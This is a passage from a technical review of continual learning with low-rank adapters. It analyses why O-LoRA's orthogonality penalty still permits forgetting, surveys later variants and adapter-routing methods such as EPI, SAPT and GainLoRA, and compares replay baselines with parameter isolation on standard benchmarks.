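where λ sets the strength of the penalty. (The paper prints the objective without the minus sign.) The penalty discourages overlap but doesn't rule it out. In the published settings λ is usually 0.5, but for some tasks in the 15-task sequence it is as low as 0.02 or as high as 5. A developer may find it hard to choose these values without old data, because there is no direct way to see how much the old tasks are suffering.

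The penalty aims to keep each new update orthogonal to the old task's gradient, G, so that a small step leaves the old loss unchanged. If the columns of G are all combinations of A_i's columns, then A_iᵀA_t = 0 ensures that the update is orthogonal to G. An earlier method, orthogonal gradient descent, stored the old gradients, which takes too much memory for a large model. Wang and colleagues assume that A_i can replace the stored gradients because it records the directions in which the old task moved the weights.

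When training ends, a developer can merge the adapters into the original matrix:

W ← W + A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ + … + A_tB_t

The merged model is the same size as the original, but the developer still has to keep each A_i separately to compute the penalty for later tasks.

### Why orthogonal updates can still cause forgetting

The penalty limits the directions that a new adapter can add to the output, but it doesn't stop the adapter from responding to old inputs. A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show the problem. Leave out W, which contributes the same amount before and after, and take two adapters of rank 1:

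| | Output side | Input side |
|---|---|---|
| Old task | A₁ = (1, 0) | B₁ = (1, 0) |
| New task | A₂ = (0, 1) | B₂ = (1, 1) |

A₁ and A₂ are at right angles, so the penalty is zero. Now take an old input x = (1, 0). Before the new task, the output is

A₁(B₁·x) = (1, 0) × 1 = (1, 0)

After the new task, it is

A₁(B₁·x) + A₂(B₂·x) = (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1)

The old input now produces a different output, although A₁ and B₁ haven't changed. If (1, 0) was the correct output, the squared error has risen from 0 to 1. The gradient argument doesn't account for this increase because the increase comes from the curvature of the old loss.

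Orthogonality protects part of the output. The first number is still 1, so a later layer that used only that number would be unaffected, but later layers normally use the whole output.

To leave the old output alone, the new adapter must satisfy A₂B₂x = 0 for every old input x. If the columns of A₂ are linearly independent, as they normally are, this means that

B₂x = 0 for every old input x

The requirement therefore applies to B₂, which O-LoRA's penalty doesn't include. In the example, B₂ = (0, 1) would leave the old output unchanged, but the new task couldn't use the first input feature because old inputs use it. Text tasks share vocabulary and often whole instructions, so their inputs probably leave few directions entirely unused.

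Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning*, build this requirement into their measure of forgetting. For a weight change ΔW, they define the cost as the average squared change in the layer's output on old inputs:

cost = E‖ΔW x‖²

In the example, the cost is 1 with B₂ = (1, 1) and 0 with B₂ = (0, 1).

It therefore matters which matrix a program calls A. Wang and colleagues use A for the output side, and *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (Cao and Wu, 2025) also describes O-LoRA's constraint as acting on the output-side matrix. But Hu and colleagues' original LoRA notation, which much software follows, uses A for the input side. The readme for the released code, *O-LoRA*, doesn't specify which matrix the penalty uses, so a developer should check the training code, because a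 penalty on the input side would behave differently.

An input-side penalty would push B₁ and B₂ towards a right angle. It would penalize the example above, where their dot product is 1, but it wouldn't guarantee protection either. With B₁ = (1, 0) and B₂ = (0, 1), an old input of (1, 1) still activates the new adapter because it contains the second feature, which the old adapter never used.

Experiments with image models suggest that the problem also occurs in practice. *LoRA-Based Continual Learning with Constraints on Critical Parameter Changes* (2025) reports that weights important to earlier tasks still change considerably under orthogonal LoRA. In *JANUS-LORA*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) identify a related difficulty. A and B train separately but affect the layer only through their product. If A changes by a and B by b, the product changes by aB + Ab + ab, so controlling the change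 to each matrix separately doesn't control the change to the product.

Wang and colleagues still found that, with the penalty, the loss on old examples rose less and T5's internal values for those examples changed less than without it. But most of O-LoRA's improvement over one reused adapter on the 15-task sequence came from giving each task new weights, which alone brought T5's average to 61.2. Adding the penalty raised it to 69.6.

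### Limited room and lost transfer

Strict orthogonality also limits the number of tasks. A layer with 1,024 outputs has room for at most 1,024 mutually orthogonal directions. Each rank-8 adapter takes up eight of them, so the layer can hold 128 orthogonal adapters before a new one has to overlap with an earlier one.

Published tests stay far below this limit. Fifteen tasks at rank 8 use 120 directions, about 12% of the total. Lowering the rank to 2 would raise the limit in a 1,024-wide layer to 512 tasks with little loss of accuracy, at least on easy tasks. On the short classification benchmark, the smaller T5-base model scored 73.0 with rank 2 and 74.2 with rank 16. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that O-LoRA still needs testing on sequences of hundreds of tasks.

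The loss of transfer could matter much sooner. Suppose a model learns to rate Amazon reviews and then Yelp reviews. The two tasks need nearly the same skill, but O-LoRA pushes the Yelp adapter away from the output directions that the Amazon adapter uses. The Amazon adapter stays active, so the model can still use what it learned from the Amazon reviews. But training on the Yelp data can't easily refine that learning, and the new adapter may have to use some of its capacity to work around it.

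### O-LoRA and general knowledge

Wang and colleagues also tested whether O-LoRA protects abilities outside the task sequence. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and then on the short benchmark. They used MMLU to measure general ability:

| Training on the short benchmark | MMLU | Average accuracy on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | |
| One reused adapter | 23.3 | 46.7 |
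| New adapter for each task, no penalty | 28.6 | 33.1 |
| O-LoRA | 33.6 | 76.8 |

O-LoRA lost 3.9 points on MMLU, while the reused adapter lost 14.2. O-LoRA still ended slightly below the 34.4 that LLaMA-7B scored before the Alpaca training.

The benchmark column also conflicts with the T5 results. For LLaMA-7B, new adapters without the penalty did worse than one reused adapter, so here the penalty accounts for the entire improvement. The comparison covers only one task order.

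The reused adapter scored below 25% on MMLU, which is worse than random guessing. The model may have stopped answering with one of the four letters, as some models stop using the required labels on TRACE. O-LoRA's advantage could therefore come partly from preserving the answer format. O-LoRA's penalty involves only earlier adapters, not the original weights, so it's not obvious why it should protect knowledge from pre-training. Keeping the new updates out of the Alpaca adapter's directions may have preserved the model's ability to follow the test's instructions.

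### Alternatives to strict orthogonality

Several later methods keep O-LoRA's summed adapters but change what counts as interference. N-LoRA looks at individual positions in the weight matrix. As Cao and Wu describe it, two updates don't conflict if no position is non-zero in both:

ΔW₁[a,b] × ΔW₂[a,b] = 0 for every row a and column b

N-LoRA tends to reduce overlap between updates by penalising the sum of the absolute values in each new update, which pushes many entries towards zero. If two updates each used a random 10% of positions, only about 1% of positions would be in both. The method doesn't need to compare the new update with the old ones, but it doesn't guarantee that they won't overlap.

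A new update can change the outputs for old inputs even if it shares no positions with the old update. In the two-dimensional example, the old update changes only the top-left entry of the matrix and the new one changes only the bottom row, but the output for the old input still moves from (1, 0) to (1, 1).

ELLA, by Das Biswas, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ELLA*, allows some overlap on purpose. Das Biswas and colleagues argue that strict orthogonality blocks useful transfer and wastes the adapter's limited capacity. They add up all the earlier updates and penalise a new one according to how heavily the earlier tasks changed each position:

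penalty = Σ_(a,b) (ΔW_t[a,b] × W_past[a,b])²

where W_past is the sum of the earlier updates. If the past change at a position is 2, a new change of 0.5 adds 1 to the penalty. If the past change is 0.1, the same new change adds only 0.0025. New tasks can therefore share lightly used positions at almost no cost. The developer needs to keep only the running total instead of every old adapter.

In the ELLA paper's own runs with T5, ELLA averaged 79.9 on the short benchmark and O-LoRA averaged 71.6, about four points below the figure in the O-LoRA paper. ELLA's penalty would also be zero in the two-dimensional example, since it compares positions and ignores the inputs. ELLA may also miss some weights that earlier tasks changed. If one task raises a weight and another lowers it by the same amount, the running total for that weight is zero, so ELLA treats it as unused. *Soft Orthogonal Low-Rank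 Adaptation for Knowledge Sharing* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also relaxes orthogonality so that tasks can share knowledge.

OLieRA, Cao and Wu's own method, replaces addition with multiplication. It changes each original weight w to

w × exp(δ) ≈ w + wδ

where δ is the matching entry in a low-rank update. A large weight therefore changes more than a small one for the same δ, and with the exact formula no weight can change sign. Cao and Wu argue that this better preserves the structure of the original network. They also apply the orthogonality penalty to the complete update instead of just one of its two matrices:

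penalty = Σ ‖exp(ΔW_i) exp(ΔW_j)ᵀ‖

This penalty can't produce orthogonal updates, because every entry of exp(ΔW), and therefore of the product, is positive. When both updates are zero, each entry of the product equals the layer's input width, for example 1,024. Training can lower the penalty only by making entries of ΔW negative, which shrinks the original weights. In practice, Cao and Wu approximate exp(δ) as 1 + δ, which could reach zero only if the updates were too large for the approximation to hold.

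OLieRA averaged 79.6 on the short benchmark, compared with 78.8 for N-LoRA, and led by 0.2 points on the 15-task sequence. If these small gains are real, they probably come from multiplying or shrinking the weights, not from orthogonality.

Spectral balancing looks at the shape of each update. Any update can be broken down into separate components, each with a strength called its singular value. Gu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Imbalance Causes Forgetting in Low-Rank Continual Adaptation*, found that a few strong components dominate LoRA updates. They argue that these components are more likely to disturb old knowledge and are also more vulnerable to later tasks. Their method gives all components of an update the same strength:

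ΔW = s UVᵀ

U and V each have orthonormal columns, and the scalar s sets the size of the whole update. The method also keeps the columns of U orthogonal to stored gradient directions from earlier tasks.

To test the idea, Gu and colleagues trained separate adapters and added them together, both as trained and with each adapter's singular values replaced by their average. Averaging reduced the interference between tasks, but it also makes the updates smaller. If the singular values are 9, 1, 1 and 1, averaging changes them to 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the sum of their squares drops from 84 to 36. Smaller updates should interfere less even if they are no better balanced. This doesn't affect the final method in the same way, because that method learns s during training. Gu and colleagues report that it beat other low-rank methods on vision-language models, but they did not test it on text-only models.

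SVC, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues built around their forgetting cost, comes closest to addressing how the model's output on old inputs changes. It breaks each of the model's weight matrices into components. Before training, it estimates how much changing each component's directions would help the new task and how much it would change the output on old inputs. Training can then adjust the strength of every component, but it can change the directions only of those with a good balance of benefit and cost. In tests on four model families and eight tasks, SVC preserved general abilities better than other methods that train few parameters.

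The original inputs are usually unavailable, so SVC uses public, unlabelled text to estimate how much a change would harm earlier abilities. This makes sense for general abilities, but if an earlier task had unusual inputs, such as a company's support tickets, public text may not show which directions the task depends on.

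## Choosing the right parameters at test time

Giving each task its own module protects what that module has learned, but the system must then choose the right module for each input. A user who pastes in a support ticket won't say which module it needs. If the system sends the ticket to the module for meeting summaries, the answer will be wrong even though the ticket-sorting module hasn't changed.

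Liang and Li (2025), in *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Language Models*, put the options into one formula. With one LoRA adapter per task, a layer computes

h = Wx + α₁A₁B₁x + α₂A₂B₂x + … + α_T A_TB_Tx

and methods differ in how they set the weights α:

| Approach | Weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Task label | 1 for the named task, 0 for the others | Someone has to supply the label |
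| Summing | 1 for every task | Every adapter affects every answer |
| Distance to stored statistics | Highest for the task with the most similar training inputs | Similar tasks are hard to tell apart |
| Learned router | Output of a trained network | Later training can change old choices |

### Progressive Prompts without labels

Razdaibiedina and colleagues' Progressive Prompts averages up to 79.5 on the 15-task sequence when it has task labels at test time. When Zhao and colleagues reran it without labels, it averaged only 7.98 on that sequence and 3.34 on SuperNI.

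The rerun removed the task label without replacing it, so the model received the prompts of all 15 tasks before every input. The original method would put only P₁ and P₂ before an input from task 2. The other thirteen prompts did not exist when P₂ was being trained, so the guarantee against forgetting no longer applied.

The other scores from the rerun support this explanation. Backward transfer on the 15-task sequence was −66.7, which, together with the final average, implies that the tasks averaged about 70 right after the model learned them. The prompts therefore worked until later prompts were added. Smaller training sets and differences in implementation could explain the rest of the gap to 79.5.

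A fairer test would keep the separate prompts and add a way to choose among them, as EPI does. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced EPI in *Rehearsal-free Continual Language Learning via Efficient Parameter Isolation*. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, with the same model and tasks and no labels, it averaged 75.15. The score of 7.98 is a good reason not to use Progressive Prompts unchanged without labels, but it is weak evidence about separate prompts in general.

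### Choosing by distance

EPI trains a separate prefix for each task, which is similar to a prompt but adds trained vectors at every layer. It chooses a prefix as follows:

1. After training on a task, run the original frozen model over the training examples. Average the last layer's outputs for each example to get a vector h.
2. Store the mean μ of these vectors for each class, and update a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction. All tasks share one Σ.
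3. For a test input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every stored mean:

   d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

4. Pick the task with the nearest mean and run the model again with that task's prefix.

Mahalanobis distance, unlike ordinary distance, gives less weight to differences in directions where inputs vary a lot. Suppose an input is 2 units from task A's mean in a direction with a standard deviation of 2, and 1 unit from task B's mean in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.5. The squared Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 4, so the input fits task A better, although B's mean is closer by ordinary distance.

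Wang and colleagues rejected the simpler rule of running every module and keeping the most confident answer, because modules can be overconfident on unrelated tasks. A classifier has to divide a total probability of 1 among its own labels, so a module for news topics may label a restaurant review "business" with high confidence.

On the full five-dataset benchmark with BERT, EPI averaged 77.3 without task labels, only 1.7 points lower than with them. Those datasets cover quite different material, while the tasks in Web of Science are related areas of research. On Web of Science, EPI finished 7.4 points below multi-task training, compared with 1.0 on a smaller version of the five datasets. Confusion between similar tasks probably explains part of that difference, though multi-task training may also benefit more from related tasks.

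EPI needs class labels to compute its means, so Zhao and colleagues could not run it on SuperNI, which includes tasks such as summarisation. Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-LoRA*, avoid this by grouping each task's inputs into clusters. Their router averages the input's token embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. It then models each task as a mixture of Gaussian distributions around its clusters, and turns the likelihoods into probabilities:

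p(t | x) = p(x | t) / Σ_s p(x | s)

These probabilities are the weights for blending the adapters. If the input is twice as likely under task 1 as under task 2, and no other task fits, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3.

Rahimi Azghan and colleagues also tested their adapters without the router, simply summing them. Averaged over two task orders, T5-Large scored:

| Use of the adapters | SuperNI score | SuperNI forgetting rate | 15-task score | 15-task forgetting rate |
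|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | 34.6 | 10.9 | 71.7 | 3.5 |
| Weighted by the router | 49.2 | 0.01 | 79.9 | 0.65 |

The router therefore adds far more on SuperNI, where the tasks need very different kinds of answers. A summarisation adapter can harm a sentiment task more than another classification adapter can. The forgetting rate on SuperNI was also 0.01 for three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

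SuperNI may make routing look easier than it is. Each task has its own written instruction, which the benchmark repeats in every example, so a router may only need to recognise that wording. Real users phrase the same request in many ways. Averaging the token embeddings also discards word order, so "Please sort this ticket and don't summarise it" would have the same average as "Please summarise this ticket and don't sort it".

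### How SAPT learns to choose

SAPT uses a learned router. For each input, it works as follows:

1. Pass the input through the model's embedding layer and keep the largest value in each dimension across all the tokens.
2. Feed the result through a small network to get a vector q, called the query.
3. Compare q with a trained vector k_i, called a key, for each adapter. This gives the attention weights:

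   a_i = exp(q·k_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / τ)

4. Blend the adapters' parameters in these proportions and run the model with the result.

The constant τ keeps the weights from becoming too uneven. If q·k/τ is 2, 0 and 0 for three adapters, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

SAPT makes this calculation during training as well as at test time, so each new adapter learns within the blend it will later be part of. Training on task t updates adapter t, its key and the query network. The older adapters and keys stay frozen, but all tasks share the query network, so each new task can change the blending weights for inputs from earlier tasks.

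To prevent this, SAPT uses a form of generated replay that needs only inputs:

1. After learning task i, save the average attention weights for its inputs.
2. Train a small generator to write similar inputs, without answers.
3. During later tasks, pass the generated inputs through the query network and penalise any change from the saved weights.

The penalty for a generated input is KL(â ‖ a), where â is the current adapter weights and a is the saved weights, with zeros for adapters added since. As printed, this would be infinite, because â gives every adapter some weight and the formula divides by those zeros. The code presumably uses the reverse order, KL(a ‖ â), which is finite.

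In the main experiments, the generated inputs amount to 2% of each training set, or 20 per task. They don't have to be very good. One generated instruction asks the model to classify the emotion in "a sentence containing monetary hardship", whereas the real one refers to a sentence containing a particular emotion. Yet Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference between real and generated inputs, probably because the router only has to identify which task an input resembles.

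The saved weights are averages over a task's test inputs, which a developer wouldn't have before deployment. Averages over training inputs would probably be similar. Using one average per task also pushes all of the task's inputs towards the same blend, even if some would benefit from a different one.

### Does forgetting move to the router?

To see what each part contributes, Zhao and colleagues removed or replaced parts of SAPT:

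| Version | SuperNI | 15-task sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 51.54 | 82.02 |
| No replay for the router | 11.12 | 10.18 |
| Ordinary training on generated examples instead | 45.41 | 76.93 |
| Separate selector, trained after the adapters | 45.90 | 77.61 |
| Each adapter trained alone, one chosen per input | 44.36 | 67.81 |

Without replay for the router, SAPT does almost as badly as one reused adapter, which scores 6.43 on SuperNI and 9.72 on the 15-task sequence. SAPT's old adapters are unchanged, and backward transfer in these runs implies that the model averaged about 49 and 79 on the tasks when it had just learned them. The scores fell because the model stopped using the right adapters.

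This is strong evidence that forgetting can still happen in the router when the adapters are isolated. But the setup is close to a worst case, because every example during training on the fifteenth task comes from that task, and nothing rewards the router for sending inputs from earlier tasks to other adapters. It can do well by giving the newest adapter a high weight for every input. In the 15-task sequence, ordinary training on generated examples recovers about 67 of the 72 lost points, but it also trains the newest adapter on old tasks, so some of the recovery may not come from better routing.

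Losses were smaller in experiments on vision-language models, which handle images as well as text. *SAME* (2026) froze the first task's experts (the adapters the router chooses among) and internal representations, and found that changes to the router alone lowered accuracy by up to 2.1%. The router's choices still overlapped with the original ones almost as much as before.

Freezing the old parts of a router doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *On Token's Dilemma*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a system that added experts and router outputs for each new task and froze all the earlier ones. Its backward transfer was still −16.67 over eight visual question-answering tasks. The old experts' scores for an old input may be unchanged, but a new expert can now score higher.

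*PASs-MoE* (2026) describes methods that keep training the same pool of experts on every task, so the router and the experts drift together. Forgetting can come from the router alone only if later training leaves the old experts unchanged.

An untrained router avoids drift from training, but it can still lose accuracy as tasks accumulate, because each new task adds another set of parameters that inputs from earlier tasks could be wrongly sent to. In Latent-LoRA, a new task also updates the covariance matrix that all tasks share, which can slightly change how earlier inputs are routed. This may explain why Latent-LoRA still forgot a little on the 15-task sequence.

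A developer can measure how much the router lowers performance by running the same frozen adapters once with the true labels and once with the router's choices. EPI's 1.7-point loss comes from such a comparison. *Beyond Routing Saturation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to vision-language models. Since its adapters never change after training, it attributes the performance gap mainly to how they are chosen and combined.

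### Protecting a learned router without replay

Liang and Li's method, GainLoRA, gives each adapter its own gate, a small network that outputs a weight between 0 and 1. The aim is for a new gate to output zero for every old input. In a simplified gate with one layer, the weight is

α = f(G·p), with f(b) = |2 × sigmoid(b) − 1|

where p is the average token embedding of the input and G holds the gate's trained weights. Since f(0) = 0, the adapter is off whenever G·p = 0.

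GainLoRA stores the directions that old inputs occupy as the columns of a matrix M. Before training, it removes those directions from G:

G ← G − M Mᵀ G

The method first removes the directions of old inputs from the initial G. It then removes them from every update, so G·p stays at zero for old inputs. Suppose all old inputs lie along (1, 0) and G starts as (0.6, 0.8). The first step changes G to (0, 0.8). An old input of (1, 0) then gets a weight of zero, while a new input of (1, 1) gets 0.38, which training can raise.

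This would fix the two-dimensional example in the previous section, where the new orthogonal adapter changed the output for an old input, because the gate would multiply that change by zero. But the constraint also keeps the gate closed for new inputs that lie entirely within the old directions. If a one-layer gate couldn't distinguish Yelp reviews from Amazon reviews, the Yelp adapter would stay off even for Yelp. Real gates have several layers, so they are better able to separate such inputs.

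In Rahimi Azghan and colleagues' comparison with T5-Large, GainLoRA had a forgetting rate of about 2.1 on SuperNI, while O-LoRA had rates of 17.2 and 11.1 in the two task orders. On the 15-task sequence, GainLoRA's rates were 0.7 and 1.1, so learned gates can work well without old examples. GainLoRA still forgets a little, and it has to keep M, which it computes from old inputs.

In *On Token's Dilemma*, Zhao and colleagues protect the router by controlling which parts of the new data train the new experts. Their system chooses experts separately for each token. They found that some tokens in the new task's data closely resemble tokens from old tasks. Training new experts on these tokens teaches the model little, and it trains the router to send similar tokens from old tasks to the new experts.

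Their method, LLaVA-DyMoE, compares the highest score among the old experts, c_old, with the highest among the new ones, c_new:

D = |c_new − c_old| / max(|c_new|, |c_old|)

During training, a token goes to the new experts only if c_new is higher and D is above 0.2. With scores of 2.0 for the new experts and 1.8 for the old ones, D is 0.1, so the token goes to the old experts. If the old experts score 1.2 instead, D is 0.4 and the token goes to the new ones. Two further penalties discourage tokens from using both groups at once and encourage the new experts to specialise. None of these rules applies at test time.

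On the eight visual tasks, the full method improved backward transfer from −16.67 to −4.67 and final accuracy from 49.7% to 57.0%. Most of the improvement came from the rule for assigning tokens. Adding a small replay buffer improved backward transfer further, to −1.55, so the assignment rule had left some forgetting that replay could prevent. The experiments show that limiting router drift doesn't require old examples, but they included no text-only tasks.

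A developer can also use replay only to train the router. *CL-VISTA* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that process video, describes MR-LoRA. This method keeps a separate adapter for each task and uses a small amount of replayed data to train the multimodal model itself to choose among them.

### Requests that fit no task or several

Many routers cannot reject an input. SAPT's weights and Latent-LoRA's probabilities always add up to 1, even if the input is unlike anything in the training data. For example, suppose each task has one cluster and an input's squared distances from two tasks are 100 and 110. Under the Gaussian formula, the likelihood ratio is exp(5), or about 148, so the nearer task gets a weight of 99.3% although the input is far from both.

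The raw distances would show when an input is far from every task. *A Multi-Head Model for Continual Learning via Out-of-Distribution Replay* (2022) multiplies each task's predicted probabilities by a coefficient based on the inverse of the input's distance to the task's nearest class, so the coefficients are all small for such an input. A developer could set a minimum and have the system turn off all the adapters and let the original model answer when every coefficient is below it.

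GainLoRA's gates don't have to add up to 1, so they could all stay near zero for a request unlike any of the tasks. But the method doesn't ensure this, because each gate trains only on its own task's data and the constraints apply only to directions that earlier inputs used.

When a request fits several tasks, blending their adapters can help. For related tasks such as Yelp and Amazon reviews, SAPT sometimes gives the other task's adapter more weight than the task's own. Confusing two tasks does little harm if both rate reviews on the same scale. Rahimi Azghan and colleagues expect blending to reduce the harm when their router can't distinguish two sentiment tasks.

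Blending is riskier when similar inputs need different kinds of answer. *ProtoAda* (2026) raises this problem for vision-language models, where a router that relies mainly on the content of the image and instruction may send tasks with incompatible answer formats to the same group of adapters. A text model could face the same problem if it has to sort support tickets in one task and summarise them in another. In both tasks the ticket makes up most of the input, so an average over all tokens may barely reflect the few words that identify the task.

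Other researchers have tested routers on larger collections of adapters, without training a model on the tasks in sequence. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) uses 48 adapters, one per task, and tests requests both with and without a matching adapter. *LoRAWeaver* (D Souza, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) also routes among adapters for 48 tasks. It represents a request as a vector while an adapter is active, then compares the vector's direction with a stored prototype for each task. The method needs no router training, and in a cross-task comparison it beat other untrained methods and came close to a trained one. Because the comparison depends on each adapter's effect on the request, routing may require more compute as the number of adapters grows.

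### Using old modules on new tasks

A router can also combine modules for a task that none of them was trained on. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 15 additional tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, three from each of the five categories in the SuperNI sequence. LFPT5 trains one shared prompt with generated replay.

| Method | Dialogue | Information extraction | Question answering | Summarisation | Sentiment | Average |
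|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 without further training | 7.5 | 6.7 | 4.3 | 12.1 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| O-LoRA | 4.4 | 9.9 | 25.4 | 8.3 | 50.4 | 19.7 |
| LFPT5 | 7.0 | 35.3 | 35.0 | 13.3 | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| SAPT | 11.6 | 29.7 | 38.0 | 13.8 | 50.6 | 28.7 |

SAPT had the best average, but part of its advantage over the untrained model, T5, may come from learning the expected answer format. T5 scored only 4.5 on sentiment tasks, where the answer is usually a short label. On dialogue and summarisation, which require longer answers, SAPT improved on T5 by 4.1 and 1.6 points. O-LoRA did worse than T5 on both, perhaps because its classification adapters stay active when the task is to write a paragraph.

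The comparison doesn't include a version of SAPT that picks a single adapter, so it doesn't show how much the blending contributes. The new tasks also all belong to categories the model had already trained on.

Results are less encouraging on tests further from the training tasks. Guo and colleagues trained video models with ten continual learning methods, several of which use routers, and tested them on general video understanding. Most of the methods did worse than reusing one LoRA adapter for every task, even though that baseline forgets a lot on the benchmark's own tasks.

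## Direct comparisons of replay and isolation

Three papers compare replay with O-LoRA on the 15-task sequence, all using T5-large. O-LoRA beat replay by 15 points in the first, but replay scored slightly higher in the other two.

| Average accuracy after 15 tasks | Wang and colleagues (2023) | Zhao and colleagues (2024) | Hazard and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reused adapter | 1.6 | 9.7 | 4.2* |
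| Replay of stored examples | 54.2 | 71.3 | 69.1 |
| LFPT5 (shared prompt, generated replay) | 69.2 | 67.0 | |
| O-LoRA | 69.6 | 69.2 | 68.8* |
| EPI (separate prefixes) | | 75.2 | |
| SAPT | | 82.0 | |
| SuRe with slow adapter | | | 75.1 |
| Progressive Prompts with task labels | 77.9* | | 78.4* |
| Multi-task training | 76.5 | | 76.3* |

Asterisks mark figures that match or come from earlier papers. The papers differ mainly in their scores for replay, which vary by 17 points, while their scores for O-LoRA vary by less than one.

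### Why one replay baseline scored 54

Wang and colleagues also report a low replay score on the short classification benchmark, 57.8 compared with 76.9 in Hazard and colleagues. The two papers' scores for O-LoRA are nearly the same, at 75.8 and 75.4. Wang and colleagues' replay run probably differed in some way, since a general difference in data or scoring should have changed the O-LoRA score as well.

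The O-LoRA paper also tested LFPT5, which replays generated examples and finished only 0.4 points behind O-LoRA on the 15-task sequence. The 15-point gap applies to one implementation of replay with stored examples.

Different task orders don't explain the low score. Zhao and colleagues used two of the three orders in the O-LoRA paper, whose replay scores average 54.1 on those two.

Hazard and colleagues blame unequal information in earlier comparisons, which they say often gave isolation methods the boundaries between tasks but made replay fill its buffer from an unmarked stream. But in their own experiments, replay with quotas and replay with a reservoir differed by at most about three points, and the reservoir version still reached 69.1 in the main results.

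Very light replay could produce a score of 54. Reservoir replay scored 66.3 with 300 stored examples and one old example for every 16 new ones, and the score is in single digits without replay, so some ratio between zero and 1:16 should give 54. This is a guess, because the O-LoRA paper describes its replay baseline in one sentence without giving a buffer size or replay ratio.

The O-LoRA paper is also unclear about which weights its replay baseline trained. It says that replay fine-tunes "the whole model", but also that every baseline except the prompt-based ones uses LoRA. In the two later papers, replay trains a LoRA adapter.

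This ambiguity matters because the learning rate that Wang and colleagues list, 10⁻³, may be much too high for training a whole model. They also list batches of 64 and one pass through the data. Hazard and colleagues used the same three settings for replay with an adapter and got 69.1, so the settings work when only an adapter is trained. When Zhang and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B in the GeRe experiments, they used a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, although the right rate depends on the model and the optimiser.

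The most plausible explanation is that the first paper's replay run trained all the weights at a learning rate suited to adapters, perhaps with very little replay. This is conjecture, but the conflicting descriptions, the missing replay settings and the small effect of task boundaries are evident from the papers.

A low replay score can also come from the choice of examples to replay, rather than from a mistake. When Hazard and colleagues switched to Llama 3.1 8B, plain replay scored 50.5 on the 15-task sequence, while replaying the most surprising examples scored 68.5. They call these results preliminary because they cover only one task order.

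### Copied figures and different settings

Hazard and colleagues took O-LoRA's score of 68.8 from a 2024 paper by Fuli Qiao and Mehrdad Mahdavi instead of running the method themselves. The scores for Progressive Prompts and multi-task training come from the same paper. Their reservoir replay scored 0.3 points higher than O-LoRA, but a gap that small means little when the two scores come from different research groups.

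Changing only the training settings raised the score of SuRe without the slow adapter from 72.1 to 77.3 on the 15-task sequence. The new settings were those Cao and Wu had reported for OLieRA, one of O-LoRA's successors. The gain of 5.2 points is larger than the 3.0 points that separated SuRe from reservoir replay in the main results.

Those runs also allow a closer comparison with the newer summed-adapter methods:

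| Method | Short benchmark | 15-task sequence |
|---|---|---|
| N-LoRA | 78.8 | 72.4 |
| OLieRA | 79.6 | 72.6 |
| SuRe | 77.1 | 77.3 |
| SuRe with slow adapter | 78.1 | 77.9 |

The summed adapters are slightly ahead after four tasks, and replay is about five points ahead after fifteen. The scores for N-LoRA and OLieRA are again copied, and Cao and Wu did not specify a batch size. SuRe's scores in the table use batches of 64. With batches of 8, SuRe scored 75.2 without the slow adapter and 77.0 with it, so its lead after fifteen tasks doesn't depend on the larger batches.

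It makes sense that summed adapters perform worse on longer task sequences, because every new adapter affects every old input. But the two benchmarks also differ in tasks and in the amount of training data per task, so the number of tasks may not be the only reason.

### Learning less or forgetting more

Zhao and colleagues provide a better test of replay against O-LoRA, because they ran both themselves and neither was their own method. They also report backward transfer, which makes it possible to work out how well each model did on the tasks when it had just learned them. For 15 tasks, that average is the final average minus 14/15 of backward transfer:

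| Method | 15-task: just learned | 15-task: final | SuperNI: just learned | SuperNI: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 82.6 | 71.3 | 50.1 | 35.4 |
| O-LoRA | 73.0 | 69.2 | 48.8 | 25.9 |
| EPI | 76.5 | 75.2 | | |
| SAPT | 83.2 | 82.0 | 52.1 | 51.5 |

On the 15-task sequence, replay and O-LoRA finish two points apart. With replay, the model learns each task well and then loses about 11 points. With O-LoRA, it loses only 4 points but scores almost 10 points lower when it first learns each task. This weaker initial learning also shows in forward transfer, which is −8.2 for O-LoRA and +1.3 for replay.

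The orthogonality penalty and the always-active earlier adapters could both cause this, but Zhao and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

O-LoRA has the opposite problem on SuperNI's more varied tasks. It learns the tasks almost as well as replay does but then loses 23 points, compared with 15 for replay. The final gap of 9.5 points is much too large to be explained by the small size of the test sets. Even with an 11-billion-parameter T5, O-LoRA still scored below SAPT with the 770-million-parameter version.

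These results are evidence against summed adapters more than against isolation in general. EPI uses no old examples and still beats replay by almost four points on the 15-task sequence. On SuperNI, where EPI can't run, the Latent-LoRA paper reports a score of 49.2 without replay. Zhao and colleagues report 35.4 for replay with the same T5 model, although the two scores come from separate studies.

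SAPT beat replay by 16 points on SuperNI, but it combines parameter isolation with replay, since its router depends on generated replay. The result therefore doesn't show that isolation alone beats replay.

Zhao and colleagues first gave replay 2% of each old dataset, or 20 examples per task, then raised the amount in steps to 100%. SAPT with 2% still performed better than replay with 100%, so more old data could not close the gap in their setup.

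### Replay on TRACE

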